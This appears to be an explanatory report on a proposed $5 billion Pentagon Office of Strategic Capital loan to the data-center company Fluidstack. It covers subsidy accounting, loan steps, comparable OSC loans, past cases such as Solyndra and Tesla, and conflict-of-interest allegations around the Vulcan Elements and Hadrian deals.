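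Defenders of the current method reply that the government borrows at Treasury rates. If defaults match the forecast, the 1990 act's method gives the actual cost to the Treasury, while fair value adds a charge that the government never pays. They also argue that the government can bear risk more easily than a bank because it can spread losses across all taxpayers and doesn't have to sell loans in a crisis. Critics answer that spreading a loss among taxpayers doesn't remove it, and that a loss in a recession hurts them more than the same loss in a boom.

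The official subsidy is the better forecast of what the loan would add to the deficit, while fair value is the better measure of how much help Fluidstack would get. A loan with no official cost could still be a large benefit to the company.

Neither method measures what the country would gain from making the parts at home. In *Government Lending 2.0*, Frost and Whitney suggest using market prices for default risk to help officials decide whether that kind of benefit is worth the cost. In their example, insuring a $100 million loan against default costs 5% a year, so officials have to ask whether the project is worth $5 million a year. For Fluidstack, the gap between 7% and 11% is $200 million a year at first, though it reflects more than default risk. Frost and Whitney warn that default insurance is not actively traded for many borrowers, and that prices can mislead when trading is thin.

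### The $20 billion request for fiscal 2027

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $20.2 billion to subsidize OSC's loans in fiscal 2027, compared with less than $1.5 billion the year before. Only $216 million of the request was in the regular annual budget. The other $20 billion was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority.

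The Department of War made the request partly because the 2025 law had not supplied enough money. It said it needed more because it had revised the average subsidy rate to about 10%. At that rate, $20 billion would support about $200 billion of loans, the amount Congress had already authorized with only $1.5 billion of subsidy.

The proposed Fluidstack loan is close in size to the loans in this plan. The Office of Management and Budget assumed that OSC would make $40 billion of loans with the new money in fiscal 2027, at an average of $4 billion each. It assumed an average of $250 million for loans in OSC's existing program. It also expected the new loans to last 40 years, rather than the 12 years used in the estimates above.

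The $20 billion was part of the Pentagon's reconciliation request, which the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts at $350 billion in total. In late May, Bloomberg Government still described the OSC money as a request and mentioned a possible second party-line reconciliation bill for the summer. By early December, there was no public sign that Congress had approved the $20 billion.

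The smaller part of the request, $216 million, made it into at least a draft House spending bill. At a 10% subsidy rate, that amount would support exactly the $2.16 billion of loan authority in the draft. The Pentagon plans to ask for another $255 million in fiscal 2028. Those two years of regular funding would total $471 million, slightly less than the $500 million needed for a $5 billion loan to Fluidstack at the same rate.

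## From talks to money: the steps, and OSC's other loans

Fluidstack and OSC would have to complete several more steps before OSC paid out any of the $5 billion. Of the 13 OSC loans to companies compared below, only one has clearly paid out any money, and one borrower has withdrawn.

### The steps of an OSC loan

The most detailed public account of OSC's loan process dates from late 2024, when the office opened its first round of equipment loans. OSC capped those loans at $150 million each and may handle a $5 billion loan differently, but its recent deals follow the same general steps.

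1. Approach. In the first round, OSC published a notice and companies applied. Large deals can also start with a direct proposal, which is how Hadrian's talks began, an administration official told ProPublica. Discussions can run for months in private. They did for Niron Magnetics, according to *Wiley Advises Niron Magnetics on $150 Million Loan Commitment from OSC* (2026), a release from the company's law firm.
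2. First review. OSC considers how soon the product could reach the market, whether the borrower is ready to buy the equipment and whether it is creditworthy, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Office of Strategic Capital Begins Its Direct Lending Efforts* (2024). It also consults the White House budget office before inviting a full application, according to a copy of the government's paperwork record on Class Weekly. None of this is normally public. Fluidstack could fail here if OSC decided that its products did not fit a covered technology category.
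3. Term sheet. OSC and the company negotiate a summary of the amount, interest rate, maturity, collateral and conditions. A private company doesn't have to publish it. Talks can break down over any of these terms, or over warrants.
4. Conditional commitment. This is usually when the public first hears of a loan, through a Pentagon press release. Wolfspeed, whose shares trade publicly, also filed its main terms with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fluidstack is private, so its terms might stay secret.
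5. Due diligence. OSC checks the borrower's finances, technology and legal position, if necessary with outside advisers whom the borrower pays. The findings stay confidential. A weak sales forecast or a missing permit could end the deal.
6. Matching capital. The borrower has to find the rest of the project's money, so private investors effectively have a veto. If they lost interest in AI, Fluidstack could have a signed commitment from OSC and still be unable to go ahead.
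7. Apportionment. The White House budget office releases the borrowing authority. A $5 billion entry would stand out in its records, even without the borrower's name. The office can withhold its agreement, or OSC's subsidy money can run short.
8. Financial close. OSC and the borrower sign the binding loan agreement. Until then, either can drop out. Banks and bondholders that have already lent to the company may also have to consent.
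9. Payment in installments. The borrower draws the money over an agreed period. If it misses a condition for the next installment, OSC can hold that money back, which limits the loss if a factory fails early.

The order of due diligence and commitment can vary. In the first round, OSC planned to complete business, technical and legal reviews before offering a term sheet and commitment letter, according to Morgan Lewis' *DoD Opens Loan Applications for $1 Billion in Funding for Critical Technologies* (2025). The Energy Department's loan office also does due diligence before making a conditional commitment, according to the department's *Getting to Know LPO* (2023). But OSC's recent borrowers have signed commitments before due diligence was finished. An OSC commitment is therefore probably a weaker sign that a loan will close than one from the Energy Department.

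Apportionment can also come early. Amounts matching the loans to Performance Drone Works and Sila appeared in the budget records within weeks of the commitments, long before either company could have met all its conditions.

### What OSC asks of a borrower

Applicants in the first round had to supply three years of audited accounts, if they had them, along with their main contracts and a financial model covering good and bad outcomes. The form, the Office of Strategic Capital's *Application Part 2*, also includes a question about whether commercial financing is available. Fluidstack might find that awkward to answer, because OSC's money looks less necessary if private lenders would finance the factory, and OSC would want to know why if they wouldn't.

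The Office of Strategic Capital's *OSC Credit Program FAQs* (2024) adds several details that bear on Fluidstack's case:

- A product can qualify if it enables the production or operation of a covered technology, which would help a maker of power or cooling equipment.
- OSC won't finance a project that gets most of its revenue from the federal government. Fluidstack's commercial customers are an advantage here.
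- Foreign owners are acceptable in principle, but OSC reviews owners and senior managers for adversarial control and criminal risk.
- Federal environmental and wage rules apply to most of the loans. At least half the tonnage of any goods that OSC finances and the borrower ships by sea must travel on US vessels, which would matter if Fluidstack imported machinery or transformers.

The same guidance allows OSC to fund up to 80% of a project's cost. This seems to conflict with the strict reading of section 149, under which 80% of the money for a technology must come from outside the federal government. Under the guidance, a $5 billion loan could support a $6.25 billion project, and Fluidstack would need $1.25 billion from elsewhere, instead of the $20 billion it would need under the strict reading. OSC evidently didn't think the statute limited it to a fifth of a project's cost. But the guidance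 covered only the first equipment loans, which had their own eligibility rules under a 2024 appropriations act, so OSC could treat Fluidstack differently.

### The loans so far

The table covers OSC's main announced loans to companies. A dash marks a detail that remains unconfirmed.

| Borrower | Announced | Amount | Product or project | Money from elsewhere | Government stake | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
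| MP Materials | August 2025 | $150 million | Heavy rare earths | – | $400 million of preferred stock and a warrant, in a wider deal | Closed |
| Vulcan Elements | November 2025 | $620 million | Rare-earth magnets | $550 million private, $50 million federal | Warrants, plus $50 million of equity for the Commerce Department | Conditional |
| ReElement | November 2025 | $80 million | Rare-earth processing | – | Warrants planned | Borrower withdrew |
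| Phoenix Tailings | June 2026 | $500 million | Rare-earth metals | About $500 million | – | Conditional |
| Energy Fuels | June 2026 | $725 million | Rare earths and other critical materials | – | – | Conditional |
| Performance Drone Works | July 2026 | Up to $820 million | Drone components | Private, amount not given | – | Conditional |
| Sila | August 2026 | Up to $1.4 billion | Battery materials and cells | – | – | Conditional |
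| Niron Magnetics | August 2026 | $150 million | Magnets without rare earths | About $455 million | – | Conditional |
| Wolfspeed | October 2026 | Up to $1.5 billion | Silicon carbide and gallium nitride | At least $750 million | Warrants for up to 7.5% | Conditional |
| PsiQuantum | October 2026 | Up to $150 million | Quantum-computer prototypes | Company money, amount not given | – | Conditional |
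| Stoke Space | By early November 2026 | $150 million | Launchpad | Private, amount not given | – | Conditional |
| LeoLabs | November 2026 | Up to $150 million | Space radars | $150 million | – | Conditional |
| Rocket Lab | November 2026 | $150 million | Neutron rocket | – | – | Conditional |

The list isn't complete. Newspim, citing the Journal, also mentions OSC agreements with two drone companies, Unusual Machines and Neros. Newsroom America lists a $400 million commitment to Sunrise Energy Metals, an Australian scandium company, but doesn't specify how much of it is a loan.

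Setty (2026), in *DOD Inks $925M In Loans For US Defense Manufacturing*, reported more conditional commitments in early November, to companies in battery materials, semiconductors, radar and drones. If LeoLabs is the radar company, the others account for $775 million of the $925 million. OSC's commitments since the Fluidstack story would then total about $2.9 billion, well short of the $5 billion proposed for Fluidstack.

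Of the 13 loans in the table, six are for exactly $150 million, the old ceiling on equipment loans, and six are for between $500 million and $1.5 billion. ReElement's fits neither group. Only Sila's and Wolfspeed's loans are in the $1 billion to $5 billion range that Lorch said OSC was concentrating on. Fluidstack's loan would be more than three times the size of Wolfspeed's and about three-quarters of the total for all 13.

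OSC loans have no standard ratio of private to OSC money, although one to one is the most common where the amounts are public. LeoLabs has that ratio. Phoenix Tailings roughly does too, with a package of about $1 billion including private capital, according to the Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Signs $500 Million Conditional Loan Commitment*. Wolfspeed would need to contribute only 50 cents for each OSC dollar. Niron's plant would cost $605 million, so the company would need to find about three dollars elsewhere for each OSC dollar. Even that outside share, 75%, is below the 80% in section 149.

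Some announcements mention funding besides OSC's loan without giving an amount. The Department of War's *The Office of Strategic Capital Signs $820 Million Conditional Loan Commitment* describes private capital committed alongside OSC's loan to Performance Drone Works, and ExecutiveGov's *OSC Provides Stoke Space $150M Conditional Launchpad Loan* likewise gives no amount for Stoke's private capital. Sila had just raised $300 million in equity when it received its commitment, according to Pulse 2.0's *Sila Receives Conditional $1.4 Billion U.S. Department Of War Loan Commitment*, but it isn't clear that OSC counts that money as a match.

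### The one loan that closed

The MP Materials loan moved unusually fast. Congress provided the money on 4 July 2025, and OSC had signed the loan by 10 August. The Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Announces First Loan Through DoD Agreement* described the loan as already executed, with no public conditional stage beforehand.

The loan to MP Materials isn't a good guide to how quickly Fluidstack might close, because it was a small part of a much larger deal. The Pentagon also bought $400 million of MP's preferred stock, guaranteed a minimum price for some of its products for ten years, and agreed to buy magnets from a planned factory for ten years, according to Hogan Lovells. A lender takes much less risk when the government has promised to support the borrower's sales, and nobody has reported a similar promise to Fluidstack.

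Vulcan Elements is a more ordinary case. It received its conditional commitment on 21 November 2025, and no payment had been reported 11 months later, according to *Pentagon loan commitment to Vulcan Elements* (2026) by Follow the Grift, a site that tracks the Trump family's business interests. The Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Agrees to Joint $700M Conditional Loan Commitment* gives no closing date and says the wait varies by project.

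Most of the other commitments are less than six months old, so the low number of closings doesn't indicate a high failure rate. Some of the projects will take years. Phoenix Tailings (2026) aims to start operating its new plant in 2028, and LeoLabs plans to finish two radar factories the same year, according to ExecutiveGov's *OSC Signs $150M Conditional Loan With LeoLabs for SDA Radars*.

### Wolfspeed

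The largest loan OSC has announced is to Wolfspeed, whose products are fairly close to the hardware Fluidstack might make. Wolfspeed's silicon carbide goes into devices that convert and control electric power, and the company counts AI among its markets.

Wolfspeed would use the first $600 million of the $1.5 billion loan to pay off secured debt due in 2030, according to The Vanguard USA's *Wolfspeed gets $1.5B conditional Pentagon loan for SiC, GaN*, which summarizes the company's filing. The other $900 million would come in installments of $200 million to $400 million for new production of silicon carbide, gallium nitride and radiation-hardened parts. Wolfspeed would have three years to draw the money.

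It first has to satisfy a long list of conditions:

- Congress must have provided the necessary authority and money, and the White House budget office must agree.
- OSC must finish its due diligence.
- Customers must sign purchase agreements that OSC finds acceptable.
- Wolfspeed must make reasonable efforts to turn most of its convertible notes, a type of debt that can become shares, into equity.
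- Existing lenders must consent, as Tom's Hardware's *Department of War dishes out $1.5 billion loan commitment* notes.
- To draw the money, Wolfspeed must contribute at least $750 million that it received after 28 June 2026, unless OSC sets a different amount.

The condition on purchase agreements would be the hardest for Fluidstack to meet if its factory mainly supplied its own sites. An order from Fluidstack's own data-center business would give OSC much less protection than one from an unrelated company.

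Wolfspeed's filing also gives some idea of what a $5 billion loan to Fluidstack might look like on similar terms:

- Fluidstack would have to contribute $2.5 billion, slightly more than all the equity it has reportedly raised. If OSC counted only recent money, as with Wolfspeed, much of that equity might not qualify.
- The interest rate would be 1.25 to 1.75 percentage points above the rate on comparable Treasury debt. With the Treasury rate at 4.3%, Fluidstack would pay about 5.6% to 6.1%, far below the 11% that Volta had to offer private lenders.
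- Wolfspeed's loan would last 30 years. At 6%, equal annual payments on $5 billion over that period would be about $363 million, compared with $515 million over 15 years. But OSC's 2024 guidance limits the repayment period to the useful life of whatever it finances, and much of a factory's machinery would wear out sooner.
- The Pentagon would receive warrants for up to 7.5% of the company. At an $18 billion valuation, those shares would be worth $1.35 billion, although the warrants would be worth less because the Pentagon would still have to pay for the shares. Wolfspeed's price would be based on its stock's recent trading average. Fluidstack has no public share price, so the two sides would have to negotiate one.

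OSC made this commitment to Wolfspeed soon after the company went through bankruptcy. Wolfspeed's court-approved restructuring took effect in September 2025 and left its old shareholders with 5% of the equity, according to Evertiq's *Wolfspeed completes Renesas equity issuance following CFIUS approval* (2026). OSC is evidently willing to consider borrowers with a difficult financial history, so Fluidstack's short record as a large company may not disqualify it.

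Earlier, in October 2024, the Commerce Department signed non-binding terms with Wolfspeed for up to $750 million toward its silicon carbide factories, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Commits $1.5B to Wolfspeed for Wide Bandgap Chips*. A year later, NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, still listed the award as preliminary.

### PsiQuantum

PsiQuantum is the other borrower in computing hardware. It is trying to build a quantum computer that works with particles of light, and it would use up to $150 million from OSC at its 140,000-square-foot site in Milpitas, California.

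Its loan has a much clearer purpose than the one reported for Fluidstack. The Vanguard USA lists test equipment for components and finished assemblies, infrastructure for assembling systems, and cryogenic equipment to keep prototypes extremely cold. The purchases are specific and the site is known, so OSC can check the prices and take the equipment as collateral.

The government was also familiar with PsiQuantum's technology before OSC offered the loan. Since 2022, the company had worked with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on a program that evaluates designs for quantum computers. In July 2026 it announced an expanded $125 million agreement with DARPA, and in September it signed for $100 million in Commerce Department incentives. The OSC loan would bring its announced federal support under these three programs to $375 million. No agency is publicly known to have studied Fluidstack's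 manufacturing in comparable depth.

The loan is also small relative to PsiQuantum, which raised $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Backs PsiQuantum in Round at $7 Billion Value* (2025). OSC would be lending PsiQuantum about 2% of its valuation, compared with 28% for Fluidstack, whose total reported equity is less than half the proposed loan. PsiQuantum could probably survive if its OSC project failed, but a failed $5 billion project could bring down Fluidstack unless the loan was confined to a separate subsidiary.

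### ReElement

An OSC commitment can come to nothing, as ReElement's did. In November 2025 OSC announced $80 million for ReElement's rare-earth processing, alongside the $620 million for Vulcan Elements. Together, the two companies expected to produce up to 10,000 metric tons of magnet material within several years.

By mid-July 2026, less than eight months later, ReElement had stopped pursuing the loan, according to two administration officials who spoke to Reuters (Mishra, 2026, *ReElement withdraws from $80m Pentagon loan process*).

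The $80 million loan that the White House budget office cut to zero in August was probably ReElement's, because the amount and timing match. Vulcan's loan was legally separate and apparently stayed in the records.

Announced totals can therefore include money that nobody will borrow. ExecutiveGov's articles on the Wolfspeed and Stoke Space commitments both cited the original $700 million for Vulcan and ReElement as earlier OSC financing, without mentioning that ReElement had withdrawn. If OSC announced a commitment to Fluidstack, similar totals would probably include the $5 billion immediately, before Fluidstack had received any of it.

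### Where Fluidstack could be now

In September the interest rate and other terms were still undecided, so the talks had not yet reached a final term sheet. Nothing official published since then shows that they have progressed.

In November, while disputing the $15 billion figure for Hadrian, a Pentagon spokesperson told ProPublica that the department had agreed to multibillion-dollar deals with other companies but not yet announced them. The spokesperson didn't name the companies. Fluidstack's loan would fit the description, but so could any other large deal under Lorch's plan.

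It also isn't clear what "agreed" meant. The two sides might have settled a term sheet, signed a commitment letter or only reached an understanding on the main terms. The spokesperson was arguing that a loan of Hadrian's size would not be extraordinary, and so had a reason to emphasize other large deals. Still, if the remark was accurate, OSC has reached at least two agreements larger than any in the table.

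OSC can keep such agreements private for some time. It must report to the armed services committees on its lending every year, but it doesn't have to publish the report, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Twelve weeks without an announcement is not especially long for a loan this size. For a new program of $500 million to $1 billion loans to investment funds, OSC has allowed just over four months between the proposal deadline and the conditional commitments, according to Mondaq's *Office Of Strategic Capital Opens Application Window*. The Energy Department commonly takes up to a year to reach a conditional commitment, according to its *Application Process*.

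The legal deadline for OSC to make new loans could become a problem if Fluidstack's loan moved slowly. If OSC made a commitment in September 2027, a year after the talks became public, and closing took another 11 months, the two sides would sign the loan in August 2028, less than two months before the deadline. Vulcan's loan had not closed after 11 months.

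## The case for the loan, the objections and who oversees it

Even if OSC can make the loan legally and before its deadline, public money may be unnecessary. Technology companies are spending record sums on data centers in 2026, and parts makers can see the demand in their waiting lists, so they already have a reason to expand. But a factory takes many years to pay for itself, and nobody knows how long the boom will last.

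### Would private money build the factories anyway?

Suppose a transformer factory costs $500 million and would earn $100 million a year for ten years if the boom continued. If the boom ended after three years, it would earn only $20 million a year for the other seven. The table shows what those earnings would be worth on opening day at 11%, the interest rate the neocloud Volta had to offer private lenders, and at 6%, an illustrative rate for a loan from OSC.

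| Interest rate | Boom lasts ten years | Boom ends after three | Average, if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | $589 million | $313 million | $451 million |
| 6% | $736 million | $361 million | $549 million |

The owner would build the factory at 6% but not at 11%, because at 11% it is worth less on average than it costs. The cheaper loan doesn't make a slump less likely, though. If one came, the factory would be worth about $140 million less than it cost, and the lender could bear part of that loss.

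Investors may also be right to hold back. If demand could collapse in three years, the country might be better off with fewer new factories. The government has a stronger reason to step in when a part is worth far more to other people than its maker can charge. For example, a late transformer can leave a multibillion-dollar data center idle. But data-center companies can solve much of that problem themselves by signing long contracts with parts makers. This factory would be worth building even at 11% if a customer guaranteed it $85 million a year for ten years. Anthropic's $3.4 billion purchase of another company's gas turbine orders suggests that some buyers will pay heavily to avoid a wait.

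Private investors are already paying for factories like these, including Crusoe's in Colorado and Fluidstack's own in Arizona. Hadrian raised $1.37 billion in equity in August, then arranged a $360 million credit line with a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley (Hadrian, 2026). Venture capital firms put $33 billion into AI and robotics for manufacturing in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to PitchBook figures that ProPublica cited.

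Some evidence supports the other side. Lenders to the data-center industry became much more cautious in the autumn, and a new factory without long-term customers would be among the hardest projects to finance. The long waits for transformers in 2025, after years of rising prices, suggest that higher prices alone had not brought enough new capacity, though Wood Mackenzie's estimates suggest that the transformer shortage has since shrunk.

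The case for public money is therefore weakest if Fluidstack would use it to assemble more modules, which private investors already finance. It is much stronger if the money would go toward making large transformers or the steel for their cores, because American capacity for both is scarce and a new plant is a long-term commitment.

The loan could also discourage other manufacturers from building factories. A rival that had to borrow at 11% might not build one if Fluidstack could borrow at 6%, so the country would gain less capacity than the $5 billion loan financed.

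### Dependence on foreign parts

A company building a data center will usually buy whichever suitable transformer is cheapest or arrives soonest. If a trade dispute later cut off supplies, utilities, hospitals and military bases would all suffer, but the price the company paid doesn't reflect that harm. A domestic factory is a kind of insurance against such a cutoff, and no single buyer has much reason to pay extra to protect everyone else.

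This is the best argument for government involvement, and it also explains why a lending office may be reluctant. Frost and Whitney point out that the benefits of a strategic loan can spread across the whole government, while the office that made it has to account for a default.

The country needs more insurance for some parts than for others. China supplies a far larger share of the country's imported batteries than of its imported transformers, so a battery plant would reduce dependence on China more than a transformer plant would. A factory that bolted imported components onto American steel frames would do little to reduce that dependence for either product.

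Critics also argue that the government has better tools than picking a company to finance. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute suggests removing permit and regulatory obstacles, or buying through the normal procurement process, according to Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026). Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, recommends long-term purchase contracts, the Cato Institute reports. If the government promised to buy a reserve of transformers, it would pay only for those delivered, and any manufacturer could compete for the order. But the promise would not give a young company cash to build the factory unless a bank lent against it.

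### A loan compared with a grant

At a subsidy rate of 10%, a $5 billion loan would cost the federal budget about $500 million. A $500 million grant would cost the same but put only a tenth as much money into factories. Loans therefore appeal to officials who want to support large projects with a limited budget.

The comparison makes the loan look better than it is, because Fluidstack would keep a grant but have to repay the $5 billion. It also leaves out the difference in risk. The government could lose at most $500 million on a $500 million grant, but several times that on the loan. A loan is also the wrong way to fund a factory that would be useful in a crisis but never profitable, because the factory could not repay it.

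### What taxpayers could gain and lose

If the factory succeeded, the government would get its money back with interest, and Fluidstack's owners would get the rest of the gains. If AI spending collapsed, the government could lose much of the $5 billion.

At 6% interest, OSC would earn about 1.7 percentage points more than the Treasury pays to borrow. On a 12-year loan with repayments of principal starting after three years, that margin would add up to about $680 million. The $2.75 billion loss from an early failure, assuming that OSC recovered 45%, would wipe out the margin on four successful loans of the same size. (These figures ignore fees and the timing of payments, which the official subsidy estimate includes.)

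The odds get worse if good borrowers repay early. The loan has no penalty for early repayment, so a thriving Fluidstack could probably replace it with cheaper private money. If it did so after three years, OSC would have earned only $255 million. A struggling borrower could not refinance this way, so OSC would tend to keep its worst loans the longest.

Warrants would give the government a share of any large success. Suppose OSC received warrants for 7.5% of Fluidstack, the maximum in its deal with Wolfspeed, at a price based on the reported $18 billion valuation:

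| Outcome | Interest margin or loan loss | Value of warrants | Government's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack fails before repaying anything | −$2.75 billion | 0 | −$2.75 billion |
| It repays, and its value stays at $18 billion | $0.68 billion | 0 | $0.68 billion |
| It repays, and its value doubles | $0.68 billion | $1.35 billion | $2.03 billion |
| It repays, and its value triples | $0.68 billion | $2.7 billion | $3.38 billion |

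Warrants would not reduce the loss in the first row, because the slump that caused the default would also make them worthless. They would cover losses only if OSC held them in many companies and a few of those companies did extremely well. By the Cato Institute's count, the administration has taken or sought stakes in 41 companies, but only 15 of those deals have fully closed.

Owning part of a borrower also creates problems. Holtz-Eakin asks who would win a military contract if a rival undercut a company that the Pentagon partly owned. The Congressional Research Service says the risks of equity stakes include preferential treatment and political influence over companies, while the possible benefits include financial returns and more private investment. There is also a separate dispute over whether OSC has the legal authority to hold equity.

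Collateral, by contrast, would limit the loss if Fluidstack failed but add nothing if it succeeded. Each additional 10 percentage points of the loan that OSC recovered would reduce the loss by $500 million. At a recovery rate of 70%, the loss would fall from $2.75 billion to $1.5 billion.

The value of the collateral, and so how much OSC could recover, would depend on which product it chose to finance. In an AI slump, a transformer plant could still sell to electric utilities, so another manufacturer might want to buy it. A plant designed for AI data-center modules would lose most of its customers at once, and its machinery would go on sale when nobody else was expanding.

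OSC has two other ways to limit its losses, according to the copy of section 149 at PolicyRisk. It can use whatever priority federal law gives the government over other creditors. It can also sell the loan to private investors if it gets good terms. A sale before a slump would end the government's exposure, but buyers would presumably pay well only while Fluidstack looked healthy.

### Solyndra and Tesla

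Two Energy Department loans from the same period are the usual examples of how this can go badly or well.

In September 2009 the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan for Solyndra, a California company that was building a factory for an unusual type of solar panel. The price of ordinary panels then fell sharply, and Solyndra could not compete. In early 2011 the department agreed that investors who put in another $75 million would be repaid that money before the government if the company failed. Solyndra filed for bankruptcy that September. It had drawn about $528 million of the loan, and the government lost nearly all of it.

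In January 2010 the department lent Tesla $465 million, mainly to produce its Model S electric car. Tesla repaid the loan in May 2013, nine years early. The department had received rights to buy about 3.1 million Tesla shares at roughly $7.50 each, but it could not use them until late 2018, and they lapsed when Tesla repaid. Tesla had just sold new shares at about $92, a price at which the lapsed rights would have been worth around $260 million.

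The results of such loans can be lopsided, though two companies are too few to show how often the loans succeed. Tesla became one of the most valuable companies in the world, but the government earned only a few years' interest. To avoid the same result with Fluidstack, the government would need warrants that remained valid even if the company repaid the loan early.

The Solyndra case also shows the risk in the OSC director's power to let other investors rank ahead of OSC's loan if that makes repayment more likely. The Energy Department gave much the same reason for doing so in 2011, when it hoped that new money would keep Solyndra in business. If Fluidstack ran short of cash while building its factory, new investors might demand the same priority.

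Fluidstack's loan would be more than nine times as large as Solyndra's. Frost and Whitney argue that agencies need to explain clearly and publicly why a risky project deserves support, partly because a failure is more likely to cause a backlash if they haven't.

### The argument over federal backstops

The talks with Fluidstack came less than a year after a public argument about whether the government should guarantee AI companies' debts. On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee could make it easier to finance AI chips. Within hours, she said that her use of the word "backstop" for this guarantee had confused her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one.

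The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, but had discussed loan guarantees for building chip plants in the United States. In a letter to the White House the previous month, OpenAI had also asked for federal loans and other help for manufacturers that supply the AI industry.

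The reported Fluidstack loan is the kind of government support Altman was willing to defend, because it would pay for factories and wouldn't protect the landlords and bondholders who finance Fluidstack's data centers. It also wouldn't be a bailout in Sacks's sense, since nobody has reported that Fluidstack needs rescuing.

That distinction could become less clear once OSC had lent the money. If Fluidstack's own data centers were the factory's main customers, a slump in one business would threaten the other. The government would then have up to $5 billion at stake and a strong reason to postpone loan repayments or lend more. Opponents can reasonably call that a partial backstop, even though OSC would not have promised one.

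### How OSC finds its borrowers

OSC began with an open competition for equipment loans and expected to choose about ten borrowers, according to Mondaq's *Significant New Funding Opportunity*. Under the Trump administration, it has moved toward approaching companies directly. More than a dozen people who had worked at the office or dealt with it told ProPublica that new leaders from Wall Street relied more on their own networks than on applications.

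This approach has practical advantages. People involved in the original process acknowledged that its design made it slow and bureaucratic. If the country lacks a particular part, OSC may do better to seek out the few companies that could make it than to wait for one to apply. Large loans also need individual negotiation.

But without a competition, it is harder to tell whether OSC chose the best borrower or just the one with the best connections. Brodie Sutherland, a mining executive, described the process as a matter of "who you know". He told ProPublica that his company had hired a lobbyist, who knew someone with past connections to OSC and got the company an introduction. Department records showed that OSC had already rejected the company for a loan, without giving a reason.

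The law requires a borrower to submit an application, and OSC has to apply its selection criteria, but it doesn't have to invite competing bids. By May, OSC had not published an investment strategy for fiscal 2026, although it had published one in each of the two previous years. Without a published strategy, outsiders can't check whether a loan fits priorities that OSC set before it met the borrower.

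Nobody has reported whether OSC or Fluidstack made the first approach, or whether OSC considered other makers of data-center equipment, such as Crusoe.

Concern about conflicts of interest at OSC predates this administration. In 2023 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that two part-time OSC advisers also worked for private consulting and investment firms, according to Task & Purpose's *Senator Warren accuses Pentagon appointees of using position for “personal profit”*. The Pentagon replied that the advisers provided legal and market research and helped draft internal policies.

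### The Vulcan Elements loan

The most serious allegations about OSC's choices involve two other companies, Vulcan Elements and Hadrian, which have financial ties to the president's eldest son, Donald Trump Jr. No outlet has reported that Trump Jr. or his investment firm has a stake in Fluidstack, or that the White House asked OSC to lend to it.

A Harvard Business School student founded Vulcan, the magnet maker, in 2023. In August 2025 the company announced $65 million of new investment, some of it from 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm that Trump Jr. had joined as a partner after his father's election. Three months later, OSC announced its conditional commitment to lend Vulcan $620 million, about three times the company's estimated value when 1789 invested.

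ProPublica reported, based on interviews and Pentagon records, that the request for the Vulcan loan came from Peter Navarro, the president's senior counselor for trade and manufacturing and a friend of Trump Jr.'s. OSC was considering dozens of companies at the time, and an unnamed Pentagon official said Vulcan's was the only deal that a top presidential aide had initiated. Staff normally took many months to examine a company, but another person involved said they finished this deal in weeks because they understood it to be a White House priority.

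It is unclear how the request reached the Pentagon, or whether the White House presented it as an order or a recommendation. After the announcement, estimates of Vulcan's value rose from about $200 million to about $2 billion, which benefited 1789 and Vulcan's other investors. Neither company has disclosed the size of 1789's stake.

Everyone involved who has commented denies that Trump Jr. influenced the loan:

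- Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said he had not spoken to Navarro about Vulcan and had "no knowledge about how this deal came together".
- 1789 Capital said it played no part in the loan and learned of it only when it became public.
- Vulcan's chief executive, John Maslin, said Trump Jr. had no role, according to Popular Information.
- The Pentagon said that no company receives preferential treatment and that investors and political connections play no role in its funding decisions.
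- Navarro called the story "fake news on steroids", and later told ProPublica that the lawmakers' accusations were a "staggering level of hyperbole", according to Salon's *Lawmakers accuse Trump admin of "staggering" corruption over Don Jr.-linked deal* (2026).

Even if Trump Jr. had nothing to do with the loan, Navarro could still have requested it. In his public replies, Navarro dismissed the story without saying whether he had made the request. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told ProPublica that presidential aides should not intervene in agencies' lending decisions, particularly when the president's family could benefit.

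The Vulcan loan also had a strategic purpose, because China dominates rare-earth processing and the Pentagon needs rare-earth magnets for missiles and aircraft. But a loan that serves a real military need can still go to the wrong company, or to the right company by an unfair process. *OSC Commits $700M to Vulcan & ReElement for NdFeB Magnet Production* (Jamison, 2025) reports that Vulcan's commitment draws on the 2025 budget law's $100 billion for critical minerals. It therefore doesn't compete with Fluidstack for the allocation that would most naturally fund data-center parts.

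### The reported $15 billion loan to Hadrian

The loan to Hadrian that ProPublica reported in November would be nearly twice the company's $7.87 billion valuation. According to Pentagon documents, Hadrian would use the money to build a dozen automated factories with other companies to make munitions, drones and other equipment. Staff had questioned whether Hadrian could expand and hire fast enough.

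1789 Capital first invested in Hadrian in 2025 and took a major part in its August 2026 funding round. In between, the Navy committed up to $900 million to a project with Hadrian to make submarine parts. Hadrian's chief executive, Chris Power, gave nearly $500,000 to Republican groups in July.

According to IBTimes UK, Politico identified the would-be borrower as the Arsenal Acceleration Network, a group of companies led by Hadrian. The group began pitching the idea in August, according to *House Judiciary Dems* (Rossel, 2026). After ProPublica published its story, Hadrian said the plan involved a broad consortium and "was never predicated on a direct loan to Hadrian". Faturechi and Davis replied in *Trump Jr. startup could get $15B Pentagon loan* that the documents they had seen named Hadrian as the borrower.

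The Pentagon disputes the $15 billion figure, and an administration official said the proposal came from Hadrian. 1789 said it does not get involved in its companies' government contracts. Trump Jr.'s lawyer, Alan Garten, said his client played no part in getting Hadrian considered for any contract and had never tried to influence government decisions for personal gain.

The evidence of White House involvement is much weaker than in Vulcan's case. One document mentions the White House's "expressed need for advanced manufacturing", but ProPublica could not establish whether the White House had any role. Banner & Backbone's *Banner Brief* rightly notes that the order of events, from 1789's investment to Navy money to a proposed loan, does not show that one caused the next.

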